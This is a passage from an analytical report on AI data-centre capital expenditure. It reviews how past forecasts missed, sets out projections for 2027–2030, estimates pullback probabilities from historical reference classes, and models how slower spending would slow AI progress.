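The Meta forecast comes from KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), which describes the $97 billion as "expenses", though the figure is apparently for capital expenditure. The Next Web (2026) reports the January consensus and its rise to $730 billion by July, using figures compiled by Reuters.

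The September forecast's miss is too large to be explained by any slight difference between the companies it covered and those in Vanguard's series. Alphabet's planned capex for 2026 is more than double the $91–93 billion that Quartz reported as its guidance for 2025. Meta plans an increase of about 94%. Amazon spent roughly $132 billion in 2025, judging by growth figures from the blogger Dubach, so its $220 billion plan is an increase of about 67%. Combined spending at the three companies would grow by about 89%, and Amazon's rate, the lowest of the three, is more than three times what analysts expected for the group.

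Analysts seem to have relied heavily on what the companies told them. After the companies announced their plans in early 2026, analysts' estimates jumped, passing $600 billion by 10 February, according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026). S&P Global (2026) noted that the July consensus for Alphabet was within the company's existing guidance of $180–190 billion, and that Alphabet then raised its guidance above the consensus. If analysts mostly follow guidance, they will probably be late to predict a cut in spending as well.

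In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found the same bias across a wider range of questions, with almost everyone expecting too little. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) underestimated the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level by July.

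These misses don't justify raising every current forecast, because they all come from one boom. Forecasters who expect growth to slow will be too low every year until the boom ends, and we can't tell from this record how they would do in the year it ends. In the fibre boom, American network capex rose 29% in 2000 and fell 6% in 2001. Raising forecasts for 2001 to correct for past pessimism would have increased their error.

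Epoch AI's projection did better than most, since it got the quarter right for the five companies combined. It was also an easier forecast, because Epoch AI had data up to the first quarter of 2026 and needed the trend to hold for only two more quarters. Its estimate also ranged from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on where it started the trend line.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The companies themselves have given only hints about 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet says its capex will "increase significantly", perhaps to $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks that a trillion dollars for the four largest is likely. Other forecasters have published figures for different groups of companies:

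| Forecast | 2027 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus for hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030 |
| UBS, hyperscalers, July 2026 | About $840 billion | About $890 billion in 2028 |
| TrendForce, nine cloud providers | Over $1.5 trillion | No figure |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, neoclouds | No annual figure | $755 billion in total, 2027–2030 |
| Stephanie Link of Hightower, data centres | No annual figure | $3–4 trillion in total to 2030 |

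The consensus forecast published by Vanguard has capex growing by about 42% in 2027 and then hardly at all. Its figures fall from $1.2 trillion in 2028 to $1.1 trillion in 2029, but because they are rounded, the forecast fall could be anything from almost nothing to 16%. If capex kept growing by 70% a year from $777 billion in 2026, it would reach $6.5 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI warns that its trends are extrapolations, not forecasts, and I doubt anyone would find that figure plausible. Still, analysts also expected a sharp slowdown in 2026, so their forecast of little growth after 2027 may reflect habit more than evidence that the build-out will be finished by then.

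TrendForce's forecast is the highest partly because it includes Chinese companies and partly because TrendForce assumes hardware will keep getting more expensive. The firm expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 40%. Part of that increase would pay for more powerful machines and part for scarce memory chips. A fall in memory prices could therefore reduce capex without any company building less.

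Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP, and it expects AI investment in the United States to rise from 1.8% in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. A chart in Parekh's newsletter puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of GDP, compared with 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. Whether AI spending is already outside the historical range depends on how each source measured it, so neither comparison is a strong reason to expect a peak soon or to rule one out. For the near term, Goldman Sachs relies on indicators such as chip rental prices and Asian imports of chip-making equipment. When it published in August, before the autumn's trouble with credit, these were all near their highest levels since 2022.

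Most of these forecasts also depend on investors continuing to supply money. Credit analysts at S&P expect six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that disappointing returns could lead investors to withdraw financing suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust. Demand for the companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice the amount in July.

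Link, an investment strategist, had expected $7 trillion of data centre spending by 2030 but lowered the figure in November to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion. Spread over four years, the new range is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year. Companies worldwide are investing roughly $1 trillion in AI in 2026, so annual spending would stay flat or fall by up to a quarter. Contrary Research cites a Goldman Sachs projection of more than $7.6 trillion by 2031, similar to Link's earlier figure. None of these forecasters gives a probability that spending will fall.

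## How well the historical rates carry over to AI spending

The samples of past bets can supply the probability that those forecasters left out. But each sample counts a different kind of event, so a forecaster who switches samples also changes which event the probability describes.

### Four reference classes over three years

The table applies four classes to the three years from the end of 2026. The first three results assume a constant hazard rate.

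| Reference class | What happened | Past rate | Implied result by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google products | Google closed a product | 8.6% a year | 24% chance of a closure |
| Robotaxi sponsors | A company gave up robotaxis | 6% a year | 17% chance of an exit |
| US reactor orders, 1972–1982 | A utility cancelled a unit | 7% a year | 20% chance of a cancellation |
| US network companies after 2000 | An industry cut its capex | Down 52% in three years | Hyperscaler capex falls from $777 billion to $375 billion |

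The three probabilities are close, but they average good years with bad ones. Half of the eight robotaxi sponsors quit within about four years. At that pace, the chance of an exit within three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/4), or 41%. Utilities cancelled 20% of their unfinished reactors in 1982, and three such years in a row would put the chance of cancellation at 49%. These stretches are the worst on record, so they overstate the usual risk, but using the averages assumes that 2027 to 2029 will be ordinary years.

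Only the robotaxi class is comparable to one company giving up on AI. Dropping a Google product is more like dropping a single AI app, and cancelling a reactor is more like cancelling a single data centre. Companies already cancel data centres fairly often. According to FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all abandoned multibillion-dollar projects because of local opposition, yet forecasts of what the hyperscalers will build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1%. Companies could cancel a fifth of their planned data centres in three years and still spend as much as before by building others elsewhere.

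The network companies are the only class in the table that measures a whole industry's spending. A single bust can't give a probability, but it gives an idea of how far spending might fall. If hyperscaler capex peaked in 2026 and followed the same path, it would be about $734 billion in 2027, $474 billion in 2028 and $375 billion in 2029, only 10% below what the hyperscalers spent in 2025. If capex instead peaked in 2027 at the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect, it would still be about $670 billion in 2029. Spending could therefore go through a bust as deep as the fibre one and still be higher in 2029 than in 2025.

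The hyperscalers' own record is more relevant to the chance of a mild fall. Their capex fell in one of the last six years, by 3% in 2023. At that rate, the chance of at least one fall in three years is 1 − (5/6)^3, or 42%. Six years are far too few for a reliable rate, but it makes sense that a small dip is more likely than any particular company's exit.

### Five companies and a shared shock

If a company has an 8.6% chance of abandoning its bet each year, the bet has a 0.914^3, or 76.4%, chance of lasting three years. If Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle all face this risk and decide independently, the chance that all five bets last three years is 0.764^5, or 26%, so the chance that at least one company quits is 74%. The chance that all five quit is 0.236^5, or about 0.07%.

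The companies buy from the same suppliers and borrow from the same lenders, so their decisions are not independent. A simple way to model this is to imagine two futures. In one, which has an 80% chance, credit and demand hold up and each company has a 10% chance of quitting. In the other, a shock hits all the companies and each has an 80% chance of quitting. Each company's overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%, the same as before.

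| How the companies decide | At least one quits | At least three quit | All five quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 74% | 9% | 0.07% |
| With a possible shared shock | 53% | 20% | 7% |
| All alike | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The average number of exits is about 1.2 in every row. Linking the companies makes it less likely that at least one quits, but in this example it makes a collapse of all five about 90 times as likely. The shock's size and probability are invented, and none of the historical samples provides measured values for them. A single-company base rate of 24% is therefore compatible with almost any chance of a general collapse from zero to 24%.

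### Reasons to expect AI spending to outlast past bets

AI brings in far more revenue than most past bets did when their sponsors dropped them. Few people ever used Horizon Worlds or the Segway, while OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026.

The best reply is that AI spending is also far larger. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports a calculation by Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned investment, or 78% a year for four years. Microsoft's AI revenue recently grew faster than that, so the target isn't absurd, but growth usually slows as a business gets larger. Redwood accepts that the target is possible but thinks AI would have to displace businesses and workers much faster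 than it has so far.

Rivalry is another reason to keep spending. In *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, written for the investment firm T. Rowe Price, Eiswert (2026) argues that each hyperscaler does best by investing heavily whatever its competitors do, because a company that holds back may miss the next big change in computing. He expected the cycle to last another two to three years from January 2026 before its "first true test".

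His argument is weaker if competitors also hold back. Suppose that when its rival invests, a company gains 2 by investing and loses 5 by holding back, so it should invest. If the rival holds back, the company might gain 4 by investing but 6 by holding back too. Each company then does best by copying the other, so both may keep spending for years and then cut together. This kind of rivalry makes an early exit by one company less likely and a joint retreat more likely. It can also drive out weaker companies, as GM's exit from robotaxis suggests.

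Progress in AI is also easier to measure than progress towards a metaverse. Waymo's growing number of rides probably helped it keep its funding, and AI companies can show similar evidence of progress. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months. Eiswert thinks the most important thing to watch is whether more computing power keeps producing better models, and expects companies to keep investing as long as it does.

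But better models may not be more profitable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and cited projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. If each improvement costs several times as much as the last, customers have to value it several times as highly, or many more of them have to pay for it. Companies could also find ways to train good models with fewer chips, which would leave some data centres idle even as progress continued.

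Governments may also help by offering contracts, easier permits or a rescue in a crisis, because they want their own countries' companies to lead in AI. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because the American military cut its AI research in the late 1980s after spending heavily on it, New York has restricted new data centres, and few governments could replace even a tenth of what the hyperscalers spend.

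### Reasons to expect an earlier retreat

*The Probability Desk* (Universal Asset Owners, June 2026) estimated that the four largest hyperscalers were spending about 100% of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure, compared with a ten-year norm of about 40%. In the earlier cases, no company that kept its bet spent this much relative to its income. Reality Labs' loss, for example, never exceeded a third of the profit from Meta's apps.

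However, a company that runs out of spare cash has to slow down but can keep investing. Operating cash flow at the big five was growing by about 23% a year up to early 2026. If they spent all of it on capex, capex could also grow by 23% a year with no new borrowing. That would be a sharp drop from 87% growth, but spending would still nearly double in just over three years. This argument fails if cash flow stops growing, or if shareholders insist on getting some of it back.

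AI companies share lenders and suppliers, which makes it more plausible that one shock would hit them all at once. Redwood notes that the investment could become hard to finance if energy prices rose or lenders demanded higher returns on long-term loans. Either change would affect every borrower. 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects the big AI companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. The bank thinks the bond market is close to its limit and that AI will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from companies' own cash.

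Some of the companies depend on lenders more than others, though. Wang and Chen recommend judging each layer of the AI industry separately, because hyperscalers can have strong balance sheets while data-centre developers struggle. If every neocloud stopped building, combined spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers from 2027 to 2030 would be about 14% lower than analysts forecast. The drop would probably be smaller if the neoclouds' customers moved to the hyperscalers.

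As the comparison with fibre showed, the short life of AI chips can support a forecast of either abandoned or continued spending. A company with doubts can stop spending by not replacing its chips, but one that wants to keep its customers has to keep buying chips.

The hyperscalers spent about $1.75 trillion from 2022 to 2026. If 60% of that went on equipment that lasts five years, which is only a guess, replacing it would cost about $210 billion a year. They would need to keep spending at least that much while demand holds, but it is only about 27% of the 2026 level, so a severe bust would still be possible.

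Most of the earlier bets, apart from the reactors, faced no similar local opposition. Besides the projects that Amazon, Microsoft and Google abandoned, FutureSearch reports that Microsoft froze parts of its data-centre plans in the United States and Europe, and that Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion in Texas. FutureSearch attributes most of this to problems with permits, power and equipment, and says companies generally moved the money to other sites. This explanation is convincing for now, but it would be less so if many states followed New York, because companies would run out of other sites.

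### Warning signs and an updated forecast

The hyperscalers show few of the seven signals that appeared in the eleven earlier bets. Their budgets are rising, AI is drawing money from other projects, and they sell to both consumers and businesses. The signal they show most clearly is regulation, which had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Alibaba has come closer to missing a target, since it recently said it might lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres.

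A change of chief executive was the best-supported signal that a company would abandon a bet. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have kept the leaders who began the current build-up. Oracle replaced Safra Catz with two joint chief executives in September 2025, but its founder, Larry Ellison, stayed on as chairman. Three of the seven abandoned bets and three of the four kept ones had no change of leader, so the likelihood ratio for no change is (3/7) / (3/4) = 0.57. This would lower a 24% base rate of abandonment to about 15%, but a smaller reduction would be more sensible because the ratio is based on only 11 cases.

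The neoclouds look worse than the hyperscalers because their outside funding has become scarce and expensive. Lost funding had a ratio of about 3. The neoclouds haven't lost all their funding, since they can still sell shares, but a forecaster should give them a higher risk than the hyperscalers.

How far could the arguments about AI reasonably move a forecast? As an illustration, start with the 24% chance that one company quits within three years, which is odds of 0.31. Someone impressed by AI's revenue and progress might judge that such evidence is three times as common in kept bets as in abandoned ones. The likelihood ratio is then one third:

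0.31 × 1/3 = 0.103, and 0.103 / 1.103 ≈ 9%

Someone more worried by the cash shortage and dependence on lenders might choose a ratio of three:

0.31 × 3 = 0.93, and 0.93 / 1.93 ≈ 48%

Nobody has measured either ratio. A forecaster who applies both in full ends up back at 24%. The range from 9% to 48% is much wider than the 17% to 24% range that the product, robotaxi and reactor samples implied. A forecast of a single company's exit therefore depends more on how much weight the forecaster gives the differences than on which of these averages the forecaster starts from.

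As with the earlier signals, overlapping evidence should count only once. Hyperscalers depend on lenders because they spend more than their cash flow, so those two worries shouldn't each get a factor of three.

### The dispute over outside views of AI

Some people who forecast AI would object to starting with 24% at all. In a 2005 mailing list exchange, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same population.

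The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, writing in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that people can learn from much looser comparisons. For example, they could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, then count how often those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that if no reference class is immediately obvious, a forecaster can't invent one and call the result an outside view.

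Yudkowsky later complained in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people use the phrase "outside view" to end an argument. He thought this was justified only when the evidence is good enough to settle the matter, such as a series of replicated experiments on the same question. The LessWrong discussion of that essay includes the opposite warning, that people often explain why their own case is exceptional, as they did when they said the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. It recommends treating such explanations with a "wary open mind".

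The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view" rather than to reference class forecasting itself. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he argued that people had stretched the term to cover analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and suspicion of strange ideas. Reference class forecasting has a good record on some questions, and using the same term for these other methods makes them seem better supported than they are. He suggested naming the specific method used. Some readers replied that they still found the broad distinction useful, and that misuse was a poor reason to drop it.

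These writers were mostly arguing about the arrival of advanced AI, which is unprecedented. Kokotajlo remarked in the same post that an outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier cases. Companies have abandoned technologies hundreds of times, so Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against an estimate that one company will quit than against forecasts for the whole industry. The fibre boom is one of very few comparable industry-wide cases, and a forecaster can choose the one that supports an existing opinion.

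Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow for AI spending. The 24% comes from reference class forecasting, the $375 billion comes from an analogy, and projections that continue recent capex growth extrapolate a trend. A forecaster who labels each estimate this way is less likely to treat the analogy as a measured rate.

### Published probabilities of a fall

Few people have published a probability that AI investment will fall, and those who have define the event very differently.

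In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The odds imply a probability of 5 / (5 + 25), or 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and Marcus at about 4%. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data centres in one recent quarter, nearly nine times the threshold, so Marcus has almost certainly won. Remmelt also expected a crash by 2029, and thought investment might fall while subscriptions held up. The bet's criteria would have missed most crashes in which that happened.

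In August 2026 FutureSearch gave a 13% chance of a significant pullback in AI capex by the end of the year. Part of that was the risk that someone would count cancelled data centres as a pullback even if total spending rose. The rest was for the chance that one or two companies would announce in October much lower spending plans for 2027, which did not happen.

In mid-June, traders in a prediction market put the chance of an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 at 20.4%, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*. Only 235 people had traded the contracts, which pay out if the downturn occurs, so the price is weak evidence of what investors in general believed.

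Universal Asset Owners, which looked further ahead, gave a 20% chance to a sudden gap in capex or a rise in borrowing costs by the end of 2027, 15% to a plateau, and a combined 65% to two scenarios in which the expansion continues or proves profitable. If the risk stayed constant, 20% over 19 months would become about 35% over three years. That is higher than the 24% for one company's exit, but the 35% also covers a rise in borrowing costs, so averaging the two would mix different events.

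Banks and consultancies mostly publish a single expected path. JPMorgan expects AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth from quarter to quarter by early 2028. For 2028, Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capex to grow by 12%, while UBS expects 6%, according to Masoni. Redwood expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. These forecasts cover different groups of companies, but they are close enough to zero growth that a small fall in 2028 would surprise few of the forecasters.

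Redwood's forecast is milder than the headline about it. If hyperscaler capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and falls by 10% in 2028, it will still be 16% higher than in 2026. She does not expect a collapse, partly because companies will have to replace old equipment and partly because they want to stay ahead of their competitors.

Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also think a gradual slowdown is most likely, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). Bank of America warned that a sudden collapse would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs. But forecasters have predicted slowdowns before. Goldman Sachs found that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected AI capex to grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times.

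### What slower spending would do to AI progress

AI companies use much of their new equipment to train models and run experiments, so less spending should slow their research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate by how much. It measures progress by the time horizon of AI agents, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the agent can complete with a 50% success rate.

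In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need computing power. Both parts therefore grow more slowly when computing power does, and the model reduces to a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

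If compute growth halves, a time horizon that used to double every seven months will double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use similar algorithms but different amounts of computing power. After allowing for differences between families and tests, the researchers found that a single relationship between computing power and time horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation. They don't consider the test decisive, because the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

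They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in its computing power slows from about 2028. AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The forecast is a year old, so the exact dates matter less than the size of the delays. Slower growth causes these delays, even if spending doesn't fall.

Flat spending would still buy more computing power each year, because chips improve. Suppose spending has been growing by 70% a year and computing power per dollar by 35%. The computing power bought each year then grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.35, or about 2.3. If spending stops growing, the factor drops to 1.35. The rule measures growth in logarithms, so the new rate is 36% of the old one, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to about 19. The slowdown would take a while to appear, because companies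 would keep adding new chips to those they already had.

The largest weakness is the assumption that only computing power limits research. If AI systems could do enough of the research to keep speeding it up without more chips, progress could accelerate even as spending fell. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility and say the assumption is contestable.

A sudden cut in computing power has a different effect from slower growth. The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* compares a company whose research computing power stays constant with one that loses 90% of it. It estimates that progress at the second company would be about six times slower, with an 80% chance of a figure between 3.5 and 8. The slowdown would be less than tenfold because the company would keep its best model and could go on improving its software.

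The post's assumptions lead to a formula for the slowdown N when computing power falls by a factor of k:

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. N approaches k as β grows, and equals r if improvements don't become harder to find at all. The post also assumes that research effort responds to computing power in the same proportion at every level, so its estimate for a tenfold cut can be scaled to smaller cuts. Halving computing power would then make progress about 1.7 times slower (range roughly 1.5 to 1.9).

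*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a weaker effect, in which a company needs four times the research computing power to double its pace of progress. Halving computing power would then make progress about 1.4 times slower. The fourfold figure is an input to the model rather than a finding, but both approaches imply that the pace of progress falls proportionally less than computing power does.

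Halving spending is also much milder than halving computing power. A company that buys half as many chips as last year still ends the year with more chips than it started with, unless it retires old ones faster than it adds new ones. So even if AI spending fell the way fibre spending did, the fibre bust would be a poor guide to how much AI progress might slow.

Computing power may grow more slowly even if companies keep raising their budgets, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for one that costs $10–30 billion. A new chip factory takes four to five years. These delays would also postpone the effects of spending cuts. JPMorgan expects much of the money raised in 2027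 to pay for projects in 2028, so if budgets fell in 2028, most of the effect on AI models would probably come later.

Slower spending might matter less to people who use cheaper models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for ever larger models, the gap in computing power between the leading models and smaller ones could shrink. The most capable AI would then arrive later than current trends suggest, but other developers would not be as far behind.
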